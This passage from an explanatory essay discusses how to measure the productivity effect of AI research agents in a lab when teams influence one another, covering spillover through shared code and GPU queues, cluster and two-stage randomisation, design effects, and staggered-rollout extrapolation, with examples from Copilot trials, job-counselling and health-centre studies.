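| Capped and uncapped traffic on the same link | −5% |
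| Capped traffic on the mostly capped link and uncapped traffic on the other (approximate full effect) | +12% |
| Uncapped traffic on the mostly capped link and uncapped traffic on the other (spillover) | +16% |

The cap helped all traffic on the link, and it helped the uncapped traffic slightly more. Subtracting the 16% spillover from the 12% full effect gives −4%, close to the 5% loss measured within each link. Delays followed the same pattern. Within each link, the shortest delay in a session appeared 5% or 12% longer with the cap, depending on the link, but comparing the links with each other showed that the cap shortened it by 24%.

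In the week before the experiment, videos paused to load in 20% more sessions on one of the two links than on the other, though throughput and delay did not differ significantly. Few organisations could repeat the test, because only these two of Netflix's thousands of such links were suitable.

The cap reduced the video's data rate by about a third. For this measure, the ordinary comparisons within each link came close to the right figure, because the cap acts on each stream regardless of the others. A lab could likewise estimate fairly well how much the agent shortens the time a researcher needs to prepare an experiment, because the queue only matters once the job is ready.

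### Who uses freed capacity

The capacity that early teams free reaches the waiting teams only if no one else claims it first. In the bug example, the early teams were content with 90 results. If the agent also gave them ideas for more experiments, they might use the freed runs themselves.

OpenAI has published some evidence that researchers quickly find a use for GPUs that become available. On 7 August 2026, it restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments after preliminary signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in this work, and that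 the total fell by only about 2%.

The figures fit staff reports that researchers found other uses for the GPUs, but the figures cover only one week. OpenAI had shut down and then restricted its training environment less than three weeks earlier, so work on other models may have been recovering anyway.

More importantly, the data are broken down by model, not by team, so they do not measure spillover. The researchers who lost access to Astra may have moved their experiments to other models, in which case other teams gained nothing. Or teams that had never used Astra may have moved up the queue. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need each team's GPU time and job wait times from before and after the restriction.

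OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and reached a record in August. It notes that use of its coding agents grew over the same period, but also that its computing capacity had grown significantly since 2025. Either could have raised the number of experiments.

Growth in capacity can also hide what waiting teams lose. Suppose the pool in the first example grows from 4,000 to 6,000 experiments while half the teams get the agent. The 60–40 split gives each early team 180 experiments and each waiting team 120. Every team is running more experiments than before, so nobody complains about the queue. But if no team had the agent and all of them could use the extra time, an even split would give each team 150, so each waiting team has lost 30 experiments even though its output rose by 20%.

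The growth may also depend on the agent. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a developer whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. A lab can treat its pool as fixed over a few weeks, but over a year it may expand the pool because of the agent. Part of the rise from 100 experiments per team to 150 would then be an effect of the agent, although the early teams' advantage would be 50% with or without the new chips.

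## Randomising groups of teams instead of individuals

Comparing early and waiting teams gives the full-rollout effect if no early team is linked to a waiting one. A lab can't remove every link, but it can choose the early teams so that most links are between teams with the same access. In cluster randomisation, the lab groups closely connected teams into clusters and randomly chooses which whole clusters get the tools first.

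*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) explains the aim with two "parallel universes", one where everybody has a new feature and one where nobody does. If people don't affect one another, an ordinary experiment samples from both universes at once. But when a researcher with the agent works beside one without it, neither researcher is in either universe. When a researcher's colleagues have the same access, the researcher's work is closer to what it would be if the whole lab had that access.

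### Drawing the clusters

A lab could proceed in four steps:

1. Map the links. Using records from before the rollout, the analyst draws a point for each team and a line between any two teams that work together, with a heavier line for those that share more.
2. Cut the map where the links are fewest, so that each piece is a cluster.
3. Pick half the clusters at random to get the tool first.
4. Compare clusters, not people. The simplest analysis takes the average output of each cluster and treats it as a single observation.

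In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) use one of many ways to divide people into clusters. The analyst picks a person, sets aside everyone within two steps (colleagues and colleagues' colleagues), picks another person from those who remain, and continues until nobody is left. Everyone then joins the cluster of the nearest person picked.

Suppose a researcher works closely with ten others. If the lab tosses a coin for each person, the chance that all eleven get the agent is 1 in 2,048. If the eleven belong to three clusters and the lab tosses a coin for each cluster, the chance is 1 in 8. Ugander and colleagues study estimates that use only people who have the same access as everyone they work closely with. They show that the variance of such an estimate can grow exponentially with the number of close colleagues each person has if the lab randomises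 individuals, but only in proportion to that number if it randomises well-chosen clusters, provided each extra step through the network doesn't reach too many more people.

An analyst can also keep everyone in the comparison. Eckles and colleagues simulated experiments on networks of 1,000 people with about ten contacts each. Assigning whole clusters instead of individuals removed much of the bias, especially when people's contacts also knew one another and influenced one another strongly. Restricting the analysis to people whose contacts mostly had the same access as they did removed more bias, but often reduced precision so much that the simple comparison of everyone had a smaller overall error.

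We can use the linear model from earlier to calculate how much a given division into clusters helps. Let s be the share of a team's links that stay inside its cluster. About half of its outside links lead to teams with the tool, so an early team's exposure is s + (1 − s)/2 and a waiting team's is (1 − s)/2. The gap between them is s, so the estimate is a + s·b. If a is 20, b is 10 and 60% of links stay inside clusters, the estimate is 26, compared with 20 if teams were assigned separately and a full-rollout effect of 30.

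In a close-knit organisation, s may be low however the analyst divides it into clusters. One of the university networks in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) has 762 people, close to the size of the example lab, with an average of 44 links each. The average member is within two links of 64% of the network and within three links of 96%. With the method above, picking the first person would typically set aside almost two thirds of the network, leaving room for only a few clusters. Working relationships may be sparser than social ones, but Eckles and colleagues point out that influence also travels further with time. A team that changes how it works affects its neighbours, who then affect theirs, so spillover that stays within clusters for one month may spread between them over six.

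### When the maps disagree

A lab can group its teams using at least three kinds of records. The dependency graph shows which teams share code, calendars and messages show which teams talk to each other, and the scheduler's logs show which teams compete for the same processors. Grouping teams by one kind of link will separate many teams that are linked in the other ways. Two teams that train the same model from offices on different continents share a lot of code but have few meetings together. Two teams on the same floor may trade ideas every day and have no code in common. Teams that run very large jobs compete for processors whatever they work on.

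Some shared resources can't be split between clusters. If every job in the lab waits in the same queue, the processor map links each team to all the others, and no way of grouping the teams reduces the number of links between clusters. The same is true of a test suite in the common repository that everyone has to run.

Cluster randomisation can be worse than no clustering if it captures more of the gains from spillover but still misses the losses. Suppose the agent's direct effect is 20 extra experiments a month per team. A full rollout would add another 6 through shared code and 4 through help from colleagues, but lose 15 through longer queues, for a total effect of 15. Early and waiting teams share the same queue, so comparing them always leaves out the loss of 15. How much of the two gains the comparison includes depends on how the teams are grouped.

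| How the lab assigns teams | Code links inside clusters | Personal links inside clusters | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each team separately | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Clusters cut from the code map | 80% | 50% | 26.8 |
| Clusters cut from the meetings map | 40% | 90% | 26 |
| Full-rollout effect | | | 15 |

When the lab assigns each team separately, the estimate leaves out gains and losses that partly cancel, so it is 5 too high. With either set of clusters, the estimate includes most of those gains but still none of the losses, which more than doubles the error.

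Eckles and colleagues prove that clusters never increase the bias in a linear model if nobody's treatment lowers anyone else's outcome. This holds even if the analyst draws the clusters badly, but they reduce the bias much only if they follow the real links between teams. Competition for processors breaks the condition that nobody's treatment lowers anyone else's outcome, so a lab with a full queue would need to separate the two groups' computing budgets before it could count on clusters to help.

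### The price in precision

Clusters also make the estimate less precise. People on one team share a manager, a project and deadlines, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together, and the twenty-fifth member adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in output that lies between clusters. For clusters of m people, a trial needs more participants than an individually randomised one by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

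design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The example lab has 40 teams of 25. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the lab's 1,000 researchers provide as much information as about 294 independent ones. If the lab instead groups the teams into 8 divisions of 125 to keep more links inside clusters, the design effect is 13.4.

The table gives the smallest effect each design could reliably detect, in standard deviations of individual output. If half the people get the tool and the lab uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting (80% power) is 2.8 × √(4/n), where n is the equivalent number of independent people.

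| What the lab assigns by chance | Design effect | Equivalent independent people | Smallest detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 individuals | 1 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 40 teams of 25 | 3.4 | 294 | 0.33 |
| 8 divisions of 125 | 13.4 | 75 | 0.65 |

Monthly output in the example lab varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 experiments. On that scale, 0.33 corresponds to about 18 experiments per team and 0.65 to about 35. The lab could probably detect an effect of 21 experiments per team if it randomised teams, but not if it randomised divisions.

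Making clusters larger doesn't make up for having fewer of them. With ρ at 0.1, a team of 25 carries as much information as 7 independent people, a division of 125 carries as much as 9, and no cluster can exceed 10. The comparison may be slightly biased against divisions, because people on different teams have less in common and ρ is probably lower. With ρ at 0.05, the smallest detectable effect for divisions would be 0.48, still well above the figure for teams.

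The figure of 0.65 is also too optimistic because eight observations give only a rough idea of how much divisions vary by chance. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends a small-sample correction for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters. One common version raises the figure for eight divisions to about 0.78. Eight is also the minimum for a test that relies only on the random draw. There are 70 ways to pick four divisions out of eight, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%. With six divisions there are only 20 ways to pick three, so the p-value can't fall below 10%.

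An analyst who ignores the clusters and treats the 1,000 researchers as independent will get an interval that is much too narrow. If the agent had no effect, a test at the nominal 5% level would give a false positive about 29% of the time if the lab assigned teams, and about 59% of the time if it assigned divisions.

The lab can recover some of the loss by making better use of existing records. Hemming and Taljaard recommend also measuring the outcome before the trial. If teams' output in February correlates at 0.8 with their output in May, adjusting for the February figures lowers the smallest detectable effect for 40 teams from 0.33 to about 0.20. The lab can also exclude unbalanced draws, such as one that puts the four most productive divisions in the same group, and choose at random among the rest. With few clusters, it can't exclude too many, because if only 30 of the 70 possible draws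 remain, the lowest possible p-value is 2/30, or 6.7%.

### The argument for randomising individuals anyway

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether randomising clusters is worth this drawback. Many researchers randomise whole clinics or villages, usually to prevent contamination, which happens when people in the control group get some of the treatment. In a diet trial, for example, the control group might hear about the diet from participants who are following it. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argued for randomising individuals and accepting some contamination.

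If contamination shrinks the measured effect by a fraction c, a trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people to detect it, because the required number rises with the inverse square of the effect. A 20% loss requires about 1.6 times as many people. Randomising teams of 25 requires 3.4 times as many, and randomising divisions requires 13.4 times as many. Contamination would have to shrink the effect by about 46% to require as many people as randomising teams, and by about 73% to require as many as randomising divisions.

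Contamination in medicine rarely seems that severe. According to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental health trials, about one in eight control participants typically received the treatment. If they benefited fully, c would be 12.5% and the trial would need about 1.3 times as many people. Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, predicted that randomising clusters would be more efficient only when contamination was high, ρ was modest and the clusters were small. In the simulations of *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, individually randomised trials were more powerful in most situations, and cluster trials were sometimes at least as biased.

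This argument is convincing for a lab that only wants to know whether the agent has any effect, because it concerns statistical power. It doesn't address bias. If c is 30%, a true effect of 20 experiments appears as 14, and doubling the number of researchers only makes the lab more certain of the 14. The lab can use its usage logs to correct the estimate for leaked access, as described earlier, but it can't tell from them how much to add back for spillover.

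Spillover in a lab can also inflate the measured effect. Hemming and Taljaard call the impact of contamination predictable because it makes the two groups more alike, but competition for processors makes them differ more. An individually randomised trial could then have ample power to detect an apparent gain from a tool that leaves every team worse off once everyone has it.

Hemming and Taljaard accept randomising clusters when researchers want to measure a treatment's total effect, including what people gain from others' treatment. Their example is vaccine trials, where protection for the unvaccinated is part of the benefit. A developer that wants to know how much a tool speeds up the whole lab is in the same position.

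### Giving clusters the tool in random order

Managers may refuse to keep half the lab waiting for months. A stepped-wedge trial is a staggered rollout in which all clusters start without the tool and switch to it one group at a time, in random order, until all of them have it. The example lab could switch two of its eight divisions each month for four months. The analyst can compare each division's output with its own earlier output and with that of the divisions still waiting, which can make the estimate more precise, especially when clusters are large and differ a lot from one another.

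Because more divisions gain access to the agent over time, most of the data without it come from the early months and most of the data with it from the later ones. The analyst therefore has to separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed. The standard analysis does this by assuming that, without the agent, every division would have changed in the same way from month to month.

That is a strong assumption in a lab where new chips arrive, projects end and priorities shift within weeks. In the third month, six divisions have the agent and two are waiting. Suppose a large training run ties up one of the waiting divisions, and each of its teams completes 20 fewer experiments than usual. The average for the waiting teams falls by 10, so the agent appears to add 10 more experiments per team than it does. Because the order is random, such chance events are as likely to lower the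 estimated effect as to raise it, but with only two waiting divisions they are unlikely to average out.

Hemming and Taljaard warn that these designs may also assume a "light switch" effect that appears at once and then stays the same. But researchers need time to learn to work with an agent, and the developer may replace the model behind it halfway through the trial. By the fourth month, the first two divisions might have three months of practice and a second version of the agent, while the last two are just starting with the new version. A single estimate would mix these effects. Randomising whole divisions doesn't prevent spillover between them either, so the waiting divisions' exposure still grows with each wave.

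### Three company trials of GitHub Copilot

The largest set of randomised trials of a coding assistant inside companies illustrates several of these choices. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials of GitHub Copilot for their own purposes, and Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed them in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The version tested, from 2022 and 2023, suggested code as developers typed. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

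| Company | Developers at the start | What the company assigned by chance | When everyone had access | Estimated effect (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 616 individuals, and 1,130 others in teams averaging 6.2 people | April 2023, after about seven months | 27% (13) |
| Accenture | 320 | Individuals | December 2023, after about five months | 18% (19) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | Start dates of teams | After about six weeks | 54% (43) |

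Only the manufacturer staged its rollout, with new invitations each week in September and October 2023. The other two companies had a fixed control group that got access at the end. After exclusions, the three trials covered 4,867 developers. Their combined estimate is a 26.08% increase in completed tasks for developers who adopted Copilot, with a standard error of 10.3% and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

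The interval was wide despite the thousands of developers because output varied enormously from week to week and many developers didn't use the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards. Cui and colleagues used assignment as an instrument for adoption and gave more weight to periods when the two groups' adoption differed most.

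The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has only about 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because Cui and colleagues weighted each company's estimate by its precision. Accenture, with a tenth as many developers, has about 30%. Differences in how developers work at each company may explain part of this, but the manufacturer's first teams were also only six weeks ahead of its last. A lab that rushes through its waves could get similarly little information, however many people take part.

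Practical constraints determined much of the design. According to Cui and colleagues, the manufacturer chose a staged rollout because managers would delay access for only a limited time. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group began asking for Copilot. An AI developer would probably find it even harder to keep a new model from researchers who know what it can do.

Cui and colleagues do not discuss spillover. They adjust the standard errors for the assignment of teams, which accounts for similarities between teammates but not for their influence on one another. At Accenture, and among the 616 Microsoft developers assigned individually, someone without Copilot could have had teammates with it. The other Microsoft developers were assigned by team, which prevented this and reduced precision only slightly because the teams were small (with six people per team and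 ρ at 0.1, the design effect is about 1.5). But most of a developer's colleagues are on other teams. The paper cites an earlier finding that 36% of Microsoft's developers review code several times a day, and some of that code would have come from developers in the other group.

The Microsoft trial assigned some developers individually and others by team. Comparing the estimates for the two groups could in principle reveal spillover within teams, because they should differ if teammates affect one another. But if precision depends only on sample size, the difference would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points, as large as the effect itself. An assistant that only completes lines of code probably also causes less spillover than an agent that rewrites shared libraries, so these trials give little indication of how large the problem would be in a lab today.

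### Guidelines for trials of AI tools

Researchers have started to write standards for such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines and a catalogue of things that can go wrong, which lists contamination and interference as separate threats. The catalogue also warns against randomising individuals when members of the same team affect one another, and the main text recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match the pattern of interference.

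The advice on leaked access is more practical. It includes keeping activity logs, defining proper use in advance, and comparing people by assigned group in the main analysis, whether or not they used the tool, with a correction for actual use as a check. None of the 33 guidelines is specifically about cluster randomisation, though one is to report the intracluster correlation. The catalogue's example of interference is an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. A lab that planned only for this kind of interference could overlook competition for processors, which makes the tool look more useful than it is.

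For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines also recommend a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, and a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely size is unknown. If the clusters are split into two equal groups, a test based on the random draw needs at least 12 clusters in total to reach the 0.5% level, so eight divisions would be too few whatever the result. With 40 teams, the stricter level raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.33 to about 0.43 standard deviations, just outside the recommended range. Adjusting for output before the rollout, with the same correlation of 0.8, would lower it to about 0.26.

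## Estimating spillover by varying how many colleagues have the tool

Randomising whole clusters brings more of the spillover into the estimate, but it doesn't show how much of the estimate is spillover. To measure that, a lab can vary the share of people who have the tool and see how everyone's output changes.

### Randomising in two stages

Celli and colleagues credit Hudgens and Halloran with proposing a two-stage design in 2008. The lab first draws lots to set each cluster's saturation, the share of its people who will get the tool. It then draws lots within each cluster to choose those people. The example lab could give two of its eight divisions a saturation of 0%, two 25%, two 50% and two 75%.

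Suppose researchers' output follows the earlier model, with a = 20 for their own access, b = 10 for their colleagues' access and c = −8 for the overlap between the two. If spillover stays inside divisions, the lab will see this:

| Saturation of the division | People without the tool | People with the tool | Division average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | – | 100 |
| 25% | 102.5 | 120.5 | 107 |
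| 50% | 105 | 121 | 113 |
| 75% | 107.5 | 121.5 | 118 |
| 100% (not tried) | – | 122 | 122 |

Different comparisons in the table measure different effects:

- People with the tool minus people without it in the same division gives the direct effect at that saturation: 18, 16 and 14.
- People without the tool in a 50% division minus people in a 0% division gives the spillover on those without access, which is 5.
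- People with the tool in a 50% division minus people in a 0% division gives 21, the combined effect of their own access and their colleagues'.

The lab can estimate b from the 0% divisions, whereas b cancels out when the lab only compares early and waiting teams. If the lab also had divisions at 100%, it could measure the full-rollout effect of 22 directly by comparing them with the 0% divisions.

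### Job seekers who lost out to other job seekers

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to test whether helping some people find work harms others. The French government was paying private agencies to counsel young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. If the number of vacancies is fixed, a counselled graduate may take a job that somebody else would have got, much as an early team's experiments can push a waiting team's experiments down the queue.

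Crépon and colleagues grouped 235 local job markets into sets of five similar markets. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each saturation, meaning the share of eligible graduates offered counselling: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They then randomly chose which eligible graduates in each area would get the offer. The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start, and the outcome is whether they had a stable job eight months later.

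| Comparison | Difference in the share with a stable job |
| --- | --- |
| Offered counselling, minus not offered it in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Not offered it in areas with counselling, minus people in 0% areas | −2.1 points |
| Offered counselling, minus people in 0% areas | +0.4 points |

The last difference is indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, points out that a study without the 0% areas would have concluded that counselling works in the short run. The evidence of harm is not strong, since the −2.1 is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated harm also came mainly from men, and the researchers had no solid explanation for that.

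Many people who received an offer never enrolled, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 participants, 36 had found stable jobs because of the programme, but 48 of the roughly 2,300 non-participants in the same areas had missed out on stable jobs because of it. Ignoring displacement would have given an estimated gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss too seriously, because the data are also consistent with no net effect. After a year, the participants' advantage had disappeared.

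Displacement was much worse where jobs were scarce. Among people in high-unemployment areas who joined as the 2008 recession took hold, those without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in 0% areas. There was no significant displacement elsewhere. Similarly, a lab that measured spillover while some of its processors were idle could underestimate the spillover once they were all busy.

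Even with 235 areas, the experiment couldn't show that displacement grew with saturation. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising saturation from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 points. A lab's divisions have the same problem if they share processors. Going from 25% to 75% in one of eight divisions raises the share of the whole lab with the tool by about 6 points.

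A shared queue also affects the 0% divisions. With the saturations above, 37.5% of the lab has the tool. Suppose longer queues would make each team lose 15 experiments a month at full rollout, and the loss is proportional to the share of the lab with access. Then teams in every division, including those at 0%, are already losing 5.6 experiments a month. Comparing divisions can't detect this loss because it is the same in all of them. The two-stage design assumes that spillover stays inside clusters, which is more believable for French towns than for divisions of one company.

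The lab would also have very few clusters. With the earlier figures for variation between teams and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the difference between two divisions and two others has a standard error of about 18 experiments per team, so a spillover of 5 would be undetectable. The direct effect is much easier to estimate because the comparison is between people in the same division, which removes most of the differences between divisions. But choosing individuals within a division to get the tool splits up teams, which makes it easier for people without the tool to borrow access.

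### Extending the results of a rollout to 100%

When spillover reaches the whole lab, the lab is a single cluster, and its saturation can vary only over time. A staged rollout already varies it this way. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to use this variation to estimate the effect of a full rollout without knowing who affects whom. The lab chooses the people in each wave at random and records the average output of everyone, including those still without the tool. It then fits a curve to these averages and extends it to 100% saturation.

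Suppose the lab averages 100 experiments per team before the rollout, 107 when 25% of people have the tool and 113 when 50% do. The second step added less than the first, so the curve bends downwards. The only quadratic through all three points is 100 + 30p − 8p², where p is the share with the tool. At p = 1 it gives 122, so the estimated full-rollout effect is 22. The same answer comes from a weighted sum of the three averages:

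3 × 100 − 8 × 107 + 6 × 113 = 122

The method needs no map of connections because the waves are random. If a random share p of the lab has the tool, any one person has it with probability p, and any two people both have it with a probability of about p². Averaged over the lab, effects that depend on one person's access, such as a colleague's faster code, grow in proportion to p, whoever that colleague is. Effects that need two people to have the tool grow in proportion to p², those that need three in proportion to p³, and so on. The analyst must assume a limit on how many people's access can interact. With a limit of two, the curve is a quadratic, and the lab needs one measurement before the rollout and two during it.

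The method's main attraction for a lab is that its averages include everybody, so they also include losses from a shared queue, which the two-stage design misses. Cortez and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the assumptions hold, but they can guarantee that it becomes precise in large populations only when each person is affected by few others.

### The cost of extending the curve

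The large weights magnify chance variation. If the three averages have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of the estimate of 122 is √(3² + 8² + 6²), or about 10.4, times that of a single average. If the lab's average output varies by chance by 2 experiments per team from month to month, the standard error is about 21, almost as large as the effect.

Giving the tool to a larger share of colleagues before extending the curve lowers the factor a great deal. With measurements at 0, 37.5 and 75%, it falls from 10.4 to 2.9, but with measurements at 0, 10 and 20%, it would be about 99. Cortez and colleagues give the example of a social network that tries a feature on up to 20% of its users. A company with millions of users might be able to tolerate a factor that large, but a lab with 1,000 researchers can't.

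The lab could also fit a simpler curve, such as a straight line through the averages at 0% and 50%. The line gives an estimate of 126 at 100%, with a standard error only 2.2 times that of one average. In this example, a bias of 4 would be small compared with the gain in precision. Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a simpler curve when the right one is unknown, but the lab would not know how large the bias was.

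Anything else that changes output during the rollout causes a further error. If new chips add 2 experiments per team at each stage, the averages become 100, 109 and 117, and the curve reaches 130. That could be a good forecast of output at full rollout, when the chips would have added 8, but it makes the tool's effect appear to be 30 instead of 22. When the share with access rises by the same amount each month, a steady trend in output can't be distinguished from an effect of the tool.

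Cortez and colleagues suggest removing such trends by subtracting the change among people whom the rollout has not yet affected. This works if enough people are still unaffected. In this lab, however, the waiting teams have already gained 2.5 experiments from spillover at the first stage and 5 at the second. Subtracting their growth therefore removes the spillover along with the effect of the chips. The averages become 100, 104.5 and 108, and the curve reaches 112, so the estimated effect of 12 leaves out the whole spillover of 10.

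The lab could instead pause at 25% for an extra month and see how much output rises while the share stays the same. But some of that rise might come from people getting better at using the tool, or from improvements to shared code that build up over time. The method assumes that output depends only on who has the tool now, so it leaves out both effects.

The assumed shape of the curve matters most. Cortez and colleagues note that limiting how many people's access can interact generally rules out effects that begin only at a threshold or that level off. Examples from earlier sections show how badly the method can fail in such cases. In the single-machine queue, a quadratic through the delays at 0, 25 and 50% predicts a result will take 2.2 days at 100%, but the delay never stops growing. In the example with 100 promising ideas, a quadratic through the numbers tested at the same stages (none,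 about 65 and about 88) predicts that only 6 will have been tested at full rollout, far below the true figure.

Cortez and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks. Its estimates were correct on average, while ordinary comparisons stayed biased no matter how many people took part. But the simulated outcomes had no measurement noise and followed exactly the kind of curve the method assumes. The researchers leave studying what happens when that assumption is wrong to future work.

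### Matching teams by their exposure

If the lab has a map of connections, it can use differences between teams as well as changes over time. Tagawa offers estimators for this case. They split the total effect on a team into a switching effect, which comes from the team's own access, and a spillover effect, which is what the team would have gained from others' access if it had never had the tool.

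The analyst measures every team's growth from a date before anyone had the tool. Suppose that without the tool, each team would have gained 4 experiments since then. As before, a team's own access adds 20, and others' access adds up to 10 (this time with no overlap between them). The analyst finds three kinds of team:

- Early teams with half of their linked teams using the tool gained 29.
- Teams that never got the tool, but have the same exposure, gained 9.
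- Teams that never got the tool and have no exposure gained 4.

The early teams gained 20 more than the equally exposed teams, which is the switching effect. They gained 25 more than the unexposed teams, which is the total effect compared with a lab where nobody has the tool. The spillover effect is the difference, 5.

The calculation assumes that teams with the same exposure would have followed the same trend without access. It also requires that, at every level of exposure the analyst wants to compare, some teams never get the tool during the study. Estimating the total effect of the rollout requires some of these teams to have no exposure.

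### Health centres within 75 miles

Tagawa applies the method to community health centres, which opened in parts of the United States from 1965. The data cover 114 counties that got their first centre between 1965 and 1974 and 2,423 that never got one. The outcome is the age-adjusted annual death rate per 100,000 people aged 50 and over. Tagawa counts a county as exposed if another county within 75 miles has a centre.

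| Years since the county's first centre opened | Total effect | Own centre (switching) | Other counties' centres (spillover) | Ordinary difference-in-differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −67.1 | −17.8 | −49.4 | −24.1 |
| 2 | −140.0 | −50.2 | −89.9 | −62.7 |
| 4 | −232.8 | −73.7 | −159.1 | −74.9 |

The ordinary estimate stays close to the switching effect and is less than half of the total effect. One would expect this if centres also helped people in neighbouring counties, since the ordinary comparison group includes those counties.

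But it is surprising that a county would gain twice as much from other counties' centres as from its own. The estimated spillover on counties that never got a centre is also much smaller, at −45.7 after four years. Counties with no centre within 75 miles may be unusually remote, and mortality there might have changed differently anyway. Tagawa adjusts for characteristics such as income, urban population and the number of doctors, and finds no significant difference in trends before the centres opened, but neither step rules out a difference that appeared later.

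The size of the effect also depends on the radius, and the results don't show which radius is right. Tagawa repeats the analysis with radii of 25, 50 and 100 miles, and with other measures such as how long a county has been exposed. All of the estimates are negative, but radii of 75 and 100 miles give larger total and spillover effects than the shorter ones. A longer radius removes more of the counties that a centre might have helped from the comparison group, but the counties that remain are more remote.

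### Whether any team is unexposed

A lab's equivalent of a remote county would be a team that uses none of the early teams' code, doesn't compete with them for processors and doesn't hear about their results. A team in a secure environment with its own hardware and a separate copy of the code might come close, and so might a newly acquired company that has not yet moved to the lab's systems. But such teams are rare, and their work probably differs from everyone else's. Teams outside research, such as the legal department, may not be exposed to spillover, but their output can't be compared with that of research teams.

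Most teams are unexposed on only one map. For example, a team that builds evaluation software may use hardly any of the early teams' code, so an analyst with only the dependency graph would treat it as unexposed. But if it waits in the same queue as the early teams, it might have lost 7.5 experiments a month by the time half the lab has the agent. Using it as the comparison would then overstate the total effect by that amount.

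If every team is exposed, the analyst can still estimate the switching effect by comparing early and waiting teams with equal exposure. Celli and colleagues show that this comparison can't estimate the effect relative to a lab without the tool unless the analyst makes further assumptions. For example, the analyst could plot the waiting teams' growth against their exposure and extend the line back to zero exposure. The result depends on the assumed shape of the line, as it does in Cortez and colleagues' method, and still leaves out anything that affects every team equally.

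### What a wrong map does

Celli and colleagues simulated how much error a wrong exposure map can cause. They used the real geography of 3,109 US counties and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment to 200 of them. The treatment raised a county's own outcome by 5 and each bordering county's by 1.2. Averaged over all counties, the true effect was 0.77. An analyst who knew that spillover crossed shared borders could estimate this almost exactly.

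Celli and colleagues then gave the analyst a wrong map, which counted a county as exposed only if its centre lay within 30 km of a treated county's centre. With this map, the analyst identified just 11% of the exposed untreated counties and wrongly put the other 89%, more than 800 counties, in the unaffected comparison group. The estimated average effect fell by 0.41, more than half of its true value, because the analyst used these counties as a baseline and also counted their own gains as zero.

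A radius of 60 km captured 78% of the exposed counties and reduced the error in the average effect to 0.12. But it also misclassified about 190 unaffected counties as exposed. Including them diluted the estimated spillover on exposed counties, leaving it 0.38 below the true value of 1.41, compared with 0.30 below for the smaller radius. A lab that defines exposure too broadly may therefore estimate the rollout's overall effect more accurately but the spillover itself less accurately.

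Forecasting each county's outcome from its own past makes it possible to estimate the average effect without a map. In a version of the simulation where spillover reached every county, leaving no unaffected comparison group, the average estimate was within 0.06 of the true average effect of 1.26. But estimates from individual runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Chance differences between single counties mostly cancel out over 3,109 counties, so most of this variation must come from shocks that hit every county at once. Forecasts can't remove those shocks the way a comparison group would.

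## Randomising tasks or periods, and separating shared resources

A lab can use forecasts and exposure maps to work out afterwards what the waiting teams gained or lost. It can also design the experiment so that spillover matters less. It can randomise which tasks people do with AI or which weeks the whole lab has the agent, or it can give early and waiting teams separate code and processors.

### Drawing lots for each task

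In a task-level experiment, a researcher lists upcoming tasks, and a random draw decides which ones the researcher may use AI for. The analyst compares how long tasks take when AI is allowed and when it isn't. Every researcher does both kinds of task, so differences between researchers in skill, workload or management largely cancel out, and no team has to wait for the tool.

The design spreads spillover evenly across days with and without AI, but doesn't stop it. A researcher who has AI on Monday but not on Tuesday uses the same shared code, gets the same advice and waits in the same queue on both days. Comparing the days therefore cancels out the effect of colleagues' access, and the experiment estimates only the direct effect of the researcher's own access.

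METR ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These models are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to current agents.

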